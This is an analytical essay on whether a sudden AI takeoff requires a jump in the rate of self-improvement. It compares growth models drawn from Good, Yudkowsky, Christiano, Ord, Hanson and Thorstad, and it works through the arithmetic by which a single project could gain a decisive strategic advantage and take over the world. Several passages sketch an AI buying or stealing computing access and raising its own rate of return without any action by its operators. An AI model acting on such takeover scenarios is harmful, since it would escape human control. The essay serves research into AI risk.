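# Does a sudden AI takeoff require a jump in the rate of self-improvement? The comparison with cities, firms and economies

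## What do "sudden takeoff" and "discontinuous self-improvement" mean?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far more capable than people, or the transformation of the world that such AI would cause. Many people who expect a takeoff think self-improvement would drive it, with AI systems doing part or all of the research that produces better AI systems, so that each gain helps produce the next. They disagree about how long a takeoff would last, whether progress would depart from its earlier trend, and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Cities, companies and national economies also use gains to produce further gains, and writers on several sides of the dispute have looked to them for evidence.

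The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. His argument does not depend on when the machine is built, although he wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

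Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. Each machine might be only slightly better than the one before, or take decades to design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the missing quantity explicit. He described it as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement yields when an AI applies it to improving AI. If performance rises only with the logarithm of the computing work, each step takes many times more computing than the last and the process peters out, but if returns hold up, it continues.

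Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to show how much details can matter, though he did not offer it as an argument by analogy. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down twenty-eight minutes later. The rise was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediately released neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example separates the gain in each round from the time a round takes. For AI, that time is the generation time, from one system to its improved successor.

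### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time is fixed. At 2% a year it doubles in about 35 years, at 5% in about 14, at 19% in about four, and at 100% in one. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Fourteen doublings, the number in Fermi's twenty-eight minutes, multiply it by more than 16,000.

Exponential growth can be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad supposed that intelligence has a sensible unit and calculated that machine intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years.

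Whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on the measure. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 adds more at each step, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate also rises, so each doubling tends to take less time than the last. Some equations for such growth reach infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

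### Four claims that people run together

Someone who predicts a sudden takeoff may mean that it will be short in calendar time, that the rate of improvement will jump, that growth will be superexponential, or that one project will achieve it alone. Similar confusion goes back to at least 2007, when Yudkowsky complained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were mashing three different theses into "Singularity paste". Two of them were that technology follows smooth, predictable curves and that smarter-than-human minds would set off a feedback loop. He pointed out that the strong forms of these two theses conflict, because the feedback loop would disrupt the predictable curves.

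A takeoff can be short even if growth is exponential at a constant rate and no company achieves it alone. Suppose AI ability has doubled every month for years at a dozen companies that copy one another's methods, and it keeps doubling every month after it passes the human level. Ten months later, it will be about a thousand times the human level.

A rate jump is an immediate rise in the growth rate to a much higher level, without passing through the levels between. If an economy that has always grown by 0.01% a year suddenly starts growing by 0.1% a year and stays there, its growth rate has jumped tenfold, but output still takes about 700 years to double. Growth after the jump is ordinary exponential growth, and everybody may share in it. Something roughly similar may have happened in ancient history. The research group AI Impacts reviewed estimates of gross world product, the total output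 of the world economy. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* describes a doubling in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although output had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The estimates are too far apart in time to show whether the growth rate jumped or climbed steeply, but in either case nobody alive at the time would have found the change sudden.

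By some models that Thorstad mentions, world population grew exponentially or even superexponentially for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion people in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. If the growth was superexponential, the percentage growth rate was itself rising. The population still took 75 years to grow two and a half times larger, and this growth was spread across many countries and didn't require a jump. Growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

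A single project can overtake the rest of the world while growing at a constant rate. Suppose a laboratory starts with a thousandth of the capacity of the rest of the world and grows by 10% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%. The laboratory will draw level after a little over ninety years and then pull ahead.

The scenarios that alarm people usually combine several of these claims. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used the term "local explosion" for a takeoff in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from losing to an ordinary person to taking over the world. Such a takeoff is short and involves only one project. Hanson doubts that any one project could out-innovate everyone else by so much. Even if he is right, a takeoff shared by many projects could be just as short.

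"Discontinuous self-improvement" is best kept for a jump in the rate of self-improvement. Thorstad and others also use "discontinuity" for a break in human history, a point beyond which people's fate depends on how they interact with AI, and a smooth curve could lead to such a point. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* opens with the example of Mount Everest, whose face is gradual and continuous, though you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous throughout. He predicted that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

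### Bostrom's durations and the decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by calendar time alone. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. A takeoff lasting decades would give people time to create new laws and institutions, but one lasting a few hours might be over before anyone outside the project noticed.

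Bostrom also defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other ways, large enough to take complete control of the world. Faster growth turns the same head start into a larger lead. If ability doubles every two years, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 19% more capable. If ability doubles every month, the project is 64 times as capable. This calculation doesn't show whether a 64-fold lead would be enough to dominate the world.

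A decisive advantage also doesn't have to belong to a small group. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the Manhattan Project as an example, since the United States might have used its first atomic bombs to subdue the Soviet Union. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The AI researcher Katja Grace, who led the group, found the example plausible for the United States, which was a large fraction of the world, but thought any small group within the project would have struggled to dominate anything.

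### Christiano's doubling test

In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

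A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could still quadruple world output in five years, with a four-year doubling (about 19% growth a year) followed by a one-year doubling (100%). Such a takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. When Hanson reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014, the world economy was growing a little under 5% a year and doubling about every fifteen years, so quadrupling at that pace would take thirty. AI Impacts checked the historical record for anything faster than "slow" in Christiano's sense, and the only apparent cases were the doubling that ended in 3000 BC and, less certainly, the one before it, around the beginning of farming.

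The vocabulary has misled people, as the forum writer Raemon complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Many use "slow" to mean smooth, but a smooth takeoff could well finish sooner, because AI speeds up AI research from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously uses AI for that research until near the end. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp". The researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that both the fast and slow camps expect a superexponential loop in which AI improves AI. On the fast view, software research alone can drive the loop, and vastly superhuman AI arrives within months. On the slow view, the loop also needs robots and automated factories to make the chips and machines, and the world becomes unrecognizable within years.

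One weakness of Christiano's test is that it measures the economy rather than AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until it was close to transforming everything. Christiano replied with a simple model that adds AI output to human output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from about 1 to 100, so the total had already almost doubled, and any growth in human output would make the takeoff count as "slow".

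If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the total first doubles when AI goes from 12.5 to 125, after rising by only about an eighth in the preceding four years. The takeoff is now fast by the test, even though AI output grew by the same percentage every year. A "fast" result is therefore weak evidence of a jump in AI's own growth rate. Christiano had once given fast takeoff a 30% chance by his own test, but in the same reply he raised that to 40–50%, with most of the probability on cases near the boundary.

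In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky raised a different objection to the proposal. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, and he was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first. But he thought people watching output would get no warning, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier AI systems from affecting it much.

### Why cities, firms and economies entered the argument

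If feeding gains back into growth were enough to cause an explosion, cities, firms and economies should already have exploded. A city draws people who want to be near other people, and their arrival makes it more attractive to the next. In the Overcoming Bias post *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson argued that land around New York is valuable mainly because of how it is organized. A firm spends its profits on equipment, staff and research that may bring in more profit, and an economy does the same on a larger scale. Grace asked why we should expect steady growth when people invest money to get more money, but an abrupt explosion from intelligence. One participant in her reading group answered that modern economic growth only looks steady from the inside, and would look explosive to a premodern society. Yudkowsky answered that farming, science and computers all produced compounding gains,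 but people could never use those gains to get larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to get the equivalents of both.

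## Can growth become sudden without a jump in its rate?

Growth can become sudden without any jump in its rate, as a single equation shows. Let A be the ability of AI systems in some unit, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rise in A per year. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate climbs with A and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called singular growth, where "singular" refers to the infinity and not to a single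 actor. A model of city growth uses an equation of the same family.

### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.05 a year and r is 1.5. Growth begins at 5% a year, and the first doubling takes 11.7 years. Each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 8.3 years and the third 5.9. The tenth takes about six months and the twentieth about six days. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, and the exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t/40)². The table compares this curve with two others with the same starting point and k.

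| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |

The growth rate in the last column rises continuously, from 5% a year at the start to 20% in year 30 and 200% in year 39. Although the rate never jumps, A grows a hundredfold in the nine years after year 30. This growth is hard to predict from the early years, because the three curves are still within 15% of one another after a decade. On such a curve, a country with a small head start also pulls steadily further ahead.

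But superexponential growth does not have to become sudden. If r is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the curve reaches infinity only in year 200. The first doubling to take less than a year begins around year 186, when A is about 275 billion times its starting value. A limit on A below that level would end the process before it became fast. With r at 1.5, the first doubling of under a year begins in year 37.5, when A has grown only 256-fold. So the argument for a sudden takeoff needs either an exponent well above 1 or enormous room for improvement.

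Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. The worked example would pass this test. If world output followed that curve, the first four-year doubling would end around year 30, and the first one-year doubling would begin more than six years later. The same holds for every exponent from just above 1 up to 3, provided growth starts slowly enough. Above 3, the curve counts as fast, even though its growth rate never jumps.

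Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and Thorstad notes that it predicted an infinite population in 2026. The curve matched past population growth, but population later stopped following it. A singularity in a model is best read as the latest date by which some factor the model leaves out must limit growth, and much can change before then.

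### Where the exponent comes from in AI research

To say what r might be for AI, economists start from a model of how research produces ideas. Charles Jones proposed a widely used one in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work ("stepping on toes"). If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast. The parameter β, which is above 0, accounts for people finding the easy ideas first, so that later ones take more work ("fishing out"). If β is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 19%.

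With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to an exponentially growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI that can do research changes the calculation, because better AI then amounts to more researchers. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out how Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek handled this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They supposed that AI does research as well as people do, and they took A to be its computational efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the workforce is L = CA. Substituting CA for L gives

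dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this becomes the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is superexponential when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labor from each gain in efficiency more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.3, r is 1.5, as in the worked example. But if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, r is 0.7, and progress keeps slowing down even though machines do all the research.

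Nobody knows the true values for AI, but the history of computer chips allows a rough estimate for hardware. Thorstad cites a review by Bloom and colleagues (2020) covering 1971 to 2014. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold. In Jones's equation, those two figures imply a β of about 0.19 times λ, far below the threshold. If λ were 1 and chips could supply all the labor for designing better chips, r would be about 1.8. But chipmaking also needs factories and equipment that take years to build, and the estimate isn't direct evidence about AI software.

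The model leaves out some factors that could speed up growth and others that could slow it down. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence, since the AI workers become more numerous but never smarter. Smarter workers should only speed things up, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. But the equation also has no separate term for experiments. If researchers, human or AI, must wait for large experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips, adding more researchers will achieve less than the equation implies.

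### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so that each gain immediately speeds up further work. AI research, however, goes in rounds. A laboratory must design and train a system before it can use that system to help build the next one. Ord argues that this detail undermines much of the reasoning about singular growth, and that the important quantity is the generation time, which is how long one round takes.

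Under a strong feedback such as dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time if improvement is continuous. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each last one unit and add A² to A, then A is 2 after the first round and 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four. A never becomes infinite, because a finite number of rounds that each add a finite amount can only produce a finite total. The same is true for any feedback, however strong, as long as the rounds cannot get shorter than some fixed minimum.

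Singular growth is still possible if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. In the model, computing speed first doubles in two years, and the researchers are programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

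Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and A rises without limit as the rounds continue. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date. If A has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds will not carry it past that ceiling. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and take A past every level.

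A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths approach zero but the total still grows without limit, so no amount of improvement per round will produce a singularity. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01, the total is finite (about 101), and even tiny improvements can produce one. Ord's example adds only 1/n to A in the nth round. It is singular, but after a million rounds it has added only about 14 to A. Whether growth is singular in the mathematical sense is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone would find it dramatic.

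Even without rounds, growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is doubly exponential. If A starts at 10, it might go to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals. He suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they pick up a little from one another's work. In continuous time, such cases fall within a narrow range, and a small amount of duplication or fishing out would push growth out of it. But when improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length, no superexponential process reaches infinity in finite time.

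Each round of self-improvement probably has a minimum length. Ord lists feedback loops that range from decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process, to months for improving a model's initial training, to seconds for improving the software around a model. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects them to run out of gains if nothing else changes. He also thinks each of the slower loops has a minimum length.

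But a takeoff can still be sudden if rounds have a minimum length. Suppose that in Solomonoff's model no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so speed rises 32-fold in nearly four years. It then doubles every month, rising another 4,096-fold in the following year, though it never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord sketches a similar sequence, in which growth is exponential at human speed, becomes superexponential while AI shortens the rounds, returns to exponential at a much faster rate once the rounds reach their minimum length, and finally levels off as ability nears some limit.

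Ord's analysis also limits what anyone can learn from a short run of data. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be superexponential but would never reach infinity, though many people would take it for the start of a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how the process behaves at every later level, so returns that look explosive now could fade, and weak returns could strengthen. No measurement of current AI research can therefore establish on its own whether a singularity will happen, although Ord accepts that r above 1 over some range would be evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times.

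### Thresholds

A smooth change in a cause can also produce an abrupt change in its effect when the cause passes a critical value. In Fermi's reactor, the critical value was an average of one new neutron produced by each neutron. Yudkowsky recounts that the team raised this average gradually by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the level would keep climbing.

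When k is 0.9, a single stray neutron starts a chain that averages 10 neutrons in all before it dies out. When k is 0.99 the average is 100, and when k is 0.999 it is 1,000. At 1 and above, the average has no limit. Yet the growth rate of a chain rose without a jump as the reactor passed the threshold, from slightly below zero to slightly above it.

The reactor grew slowly only because it had to wait for the few neutrons that emerged late. Raising k by about another 0.6% would have crossed a second, far more dangerous threshold, where the reaction could grow on the immediate neutrons alone. It would then have grown about 1,200 times as fast, mainly because the effective generation time would have been shorter. Yudkowsky compares this threshold to a scenario in which an AI improves quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to more computers. The late neutrons correspond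 to new chip factories, which the AI does not have to wait for anyone to build.

Jones's equation contains a threshold of the first, quieter kind. Suppose a fixed staff of human researchers works alongside AI, the AI's labor simply adds to theirs, and λ and β are again 0.8 and 0.3. While AI contributes less than three-eighths of the labor (β divided by λ), the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the effect of the added labor, and the percentage growth rate falls. Above that share, the growth rate rises. The growth rate is therefore lowest at the threshold, and people who watched only the pace of progress might conclude that AI was stalling just as growth began to accelerate.

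The reactor also shows that an approaching threshold can be visible. The chains grew longer as k neared 1, and Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium would take the reactor past it. He could do this because he understood the physics, and Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well. Operators have to change k in a reactor, because the growing number of neutrons doesn't change it. An AI that improves itself might also raise its own rate of return, which would carry it past a threshold without any action by its operators.

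### Do weaker versions come first?

Christiano bases his case for continuity on how people develop technology. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his reasoning that people who can build an impressive thing could probably have built a slightly weaker but still impressive version a little earlier. If the technology is valuable, someone will have had a strong reason to build that version. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

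He still allowed for fast growth. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. Those intervals shrink in the same way as Solomonoff's. But he rejected a sudden start. He reasoned that AI will overtake human researchers as the main source of progress when it contributes about as much as they do, so progress at that moment should be running at a speed comparable to theirs. If AI working alone could double its ability in ten seconds, it should already have overtaken them at an earlier stage, when doubling took it about a year.

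Yudkowsky granted that something always changes continuously, but he denied that it has to be the thing that matters. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first airplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that people have, yet they have far less than 10% of people's effect on the world. He accepted that mediocre self-improvement would come first, but he thought it might last only a month or even an hour, whereas Christiano's argument depends on it lasting years.

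Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting animals for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could rise sharply as a side effect of something else. Engineers, he argued, aim directly at usefulness and would make the intermediate gains along the way. Yudkowsky replied that the human case is still evidence about what designs are possible. A fairly small set of genetic changes produced a huge range of skills at once, so AI developers might come across something similar.

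They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend in Go with only a small amount of new technology. Christiano thought the break came from a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led on small budgets. He did not expect a similar break in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on the problem.

The order of events so far favors Christiano. Ord lists early cases of AI helping to improve AI, beginning in 2016 with a system that found better methods for training neural networks. In 2022 another system discovered a faster way to multiply matrices, and by 2026 AI systems were writing code for their successors and running experiments. The period of mediocre self-improvement has therefore lasted about a decade rather than an hour. Yudkowsky could still answer that none of these systems was near the threshold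 he has in mind, so they don't show how long the final stage will take.

Christiano described how his argument could fail. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day began using it. AI's ability would have risen smoothly until then, but the speed of research would jump. His case for continuity depends on laboratories using each improvement soon after it arrives.

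### Is there good reason to expect sustained growth?

Thorstad accepts that explosive growth is possible in principle, but he objects that the people who predict it have not given enough evidence that returns will hold up while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, noting that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person of his day did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It shows that returns were high then, but an intelligence explosion requires them to stay high through many rounds of improvement.

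The objection is sound, and Ord's mathematics supports it, since a singularity depends on the whole curve. For the same reason, poor returns in one period do not rule out an explosion. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. Infinite growth would need good returns forever, but a thousandfold increase, which would already be very large, takes only ten doublings in the worked example.

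Thorstad also gives specific reasons to expect returns to fall. The first is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. This greatly affects the size of β, but the equation already includes β, and falling research productivity prevents superexponential growth only if β is at least as large as λ. The eighteenfold fall in chips was far too small to meet that condition.

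He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and no better than linear gains in weather prediction or protein folding. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord notes that Elo, the standard rating system for chess, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are equally correct, so a game rating cannot settle whether intelligence has grown exponentially. A more useful measure for self-improvement would be how much a better AI speeds up the development of the next one.

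The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. If a step that takes a tenth of a process's time cannot be sped up, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast, however fast the other steps become. Thorstad applies this arithmetic to algorithms, and it applies equally to research. Some steps, such as mining materials and building factories, probably cannot be sped up a thousandfold. One such step is enough to set a minimum generation time, which rules out singular growth.

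A takeoff could be dangerous even if growth stayed exponential. Ord considers what would happen if AI made its own development ten times as fast and the speed-up then never increased. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, which he thinks would be enough to create many of the dangers associated with an intelligence explosion. If ability had been doubling every year, it would now double ten times a year, a rise of about a thousandfold, and growth would still be exponential. The rate of improvement would jump if the tenfold speed-up arrived overnight. If the speed-up arrived gradually over five years, the rate would not jump, but progress from then on would be just as fast.

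## Must one project improve faster than the rest of the world?

AI could improve explosively without making any one project dominant, if everyone else's AI improved at about the same pace. To overtake the world, a small project has to grow faster than the rest of the world for long enough to make up for starting small. Robin Hanson based his case against a local explosion on this requirement, most fully in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He still accepted that machines will eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people, and that this could greatly speed up the world economy.

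### Hanson's argument

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many kinds of mental task. He thinks evolution has packed the human brain with specialized modules, and that most tasks use many of them at once. That would explain why people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, even if the modules vary independently. It would also mean there is no single place to improve intelligence. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better system needs much better versions of about as many.

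Hanson also thinks that innovation consists mostly of small gains. Software is fragile, so programmers spend much of their effort writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different conditions. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between two reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference. His historical example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who realized in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community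 of builders and users.

Hanson argues that feedback does not change this picture much. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but for everyone who has it, and innovators usually sell access to their improvements. If the feedback is nearly as strong outside a project as inside, it speeds up the whole world and gives the project little advantage. The project could keep its improvements secret, but it would lose revenue that could have paid for its growth.

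Hanson concludes that a project cannot take over the world unless it innovates faster than the world, because otherwise it cannot grow faster. He compares the opposite view to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000, after hearing that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. They might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry for himself and threatening the whole town with it. In fact, industry took thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to run it.

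Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson describes a small team that finds a powerful new AI architecture, keeps it secret, and within days to months has an AI that is better than the rest of the world combined at innovation, theft or both. He thought this sounded like the plot of a super-villain comic book. He listed fifteen reasons to doubt it, including that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. The list is very compressed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his assertions. The possibility of theft also reveals a gap in the 2014 argument, since a project that steals what others have built can grow faster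 than they do without out-innovating them.

### The arithmetic of overtaking

Suppose a project starts with 0.01% of the world's capacity, meaning the mix of skill, computing power and money that produces innovation. Everyone else together has 9,999 times as much. To reach half the total, the project's capacity must double about 13.3 more times than everyone else's. The table shows how often these extra doublings must occur for this project and two larger ones.

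| Starting share | Extra doublings to reach half | Time for each, over four weeks | Time for each, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 2 days | 9 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4 days | 18 months |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9 days | 38 months |

The exact share of the world's capacity needed for control matters less than the project's starting share and the deadline. If a tenth were enough, the smallest project would still need 10.1 extra doublings. Theft helps only slightly in this calculation, because a project that takes all its gains from others still needs to double its own capacity 12.3 times.

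A project's share changes according to the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's, so a rate jump that everyone shares leaves the share unchanged. If a breakthrough cut the whole world's doubling time from fifteen years to one month, the project would still have 0.01%. Hanson expects feedback to be nearly as strong outside the project as inside. If, for example, the project doubled 1.1 times a month while everyone else doubled once, it would need eleven years to reach a 50% share. By then everyone else would have doubled 133 times, and growth would surely have reached some limit long before.

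If the project has ten years and the world grows by 5% a year, constant growth of 164% a year is enough. Sustaining that rate would be extraordinary, but a project already growing that fast would need no jump or acceleration.

A four-week deadline, by contrast, would require a project that had been doubling every fifteen years, like the world economy when Hanson wrote his review, to start doubling every two days. Its growth rate would have to rise about 2,600-fold, either in a jump or in a climb too steep to distinguish from one.

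But the project may have been accelerating for years before it reached 0.01%. Suppose its capacity follows the curve from the worked example, with r at 1.5, while the rest of the world barely grows. If the project starts with one twenty-millionth of the world's capacity and first doubles in a year, it takes three years and four months to reach 0.01%. By then it has doubled eleven times and is doubling about every eight days, so it reaches half in only four more weeks. Rivals would have had more than three years to notice and copy it. Even a four-week takeover therefore doesn't require a rate jump, but it does require a large, lasting growth advantage.

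### Yudkowsky's case from the evolution of brains

Yudkowsky thinks an AI project could improve faster than the rest of the world because it could use its gains to build better minds. He expects faster or larger minds to be worth more than additional minds, and better-designed minds to be worth most of all. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always possible. He suspects that on most intellectual problems, a laboratory would do worse with ten times as many researchers if their brains were a fifth of the size.

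Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns would be large comes from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He acknowledges that these dates do not show how much intelligence rose in each interval, but adds that brain size increased at a steady or slightly accelerating pace.

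Yudkowsky draws a separate argument from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, yet it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better brain "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. If a mutation had let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and extra thinking had been worth little, evolution would have favored a smaller brain and the energy saved would have gone elsewhere in the body. He also notes that the whole improvement took only a fourfold increase in size, which counts against theories on which every step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

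Stronger natural selection could explain the same history even if returns were falling. Once early humans began to compete mainly by thinking, selection for intelligence may have become far stronger. Yudkowsky replies that population genetics limits how far returns can have fallen. If a mutation raises its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction s, it has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If later mutations had brought far smaller benefits, very few would have spread. He allows, however, that small gains in intelligence may have greatly increased reproductive success if people preferred the cleverest mates.

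Evolution improved human brains from outside, and no early human used greater intelligence to design a better brain. Yudkowsky argues that if this outside process produced steady progress, an AI that uses its own intelligence to improve itself should speed up as it gets smarter. He expects most such systems either to get stuck early or to start growing rapidly.

This evidence makes sharply falling returns below the human level unlikely, but we can infer little from it about the levels above. Yudkowsky also argues that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise steeply just past the human level, and that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes how large the returns would be.

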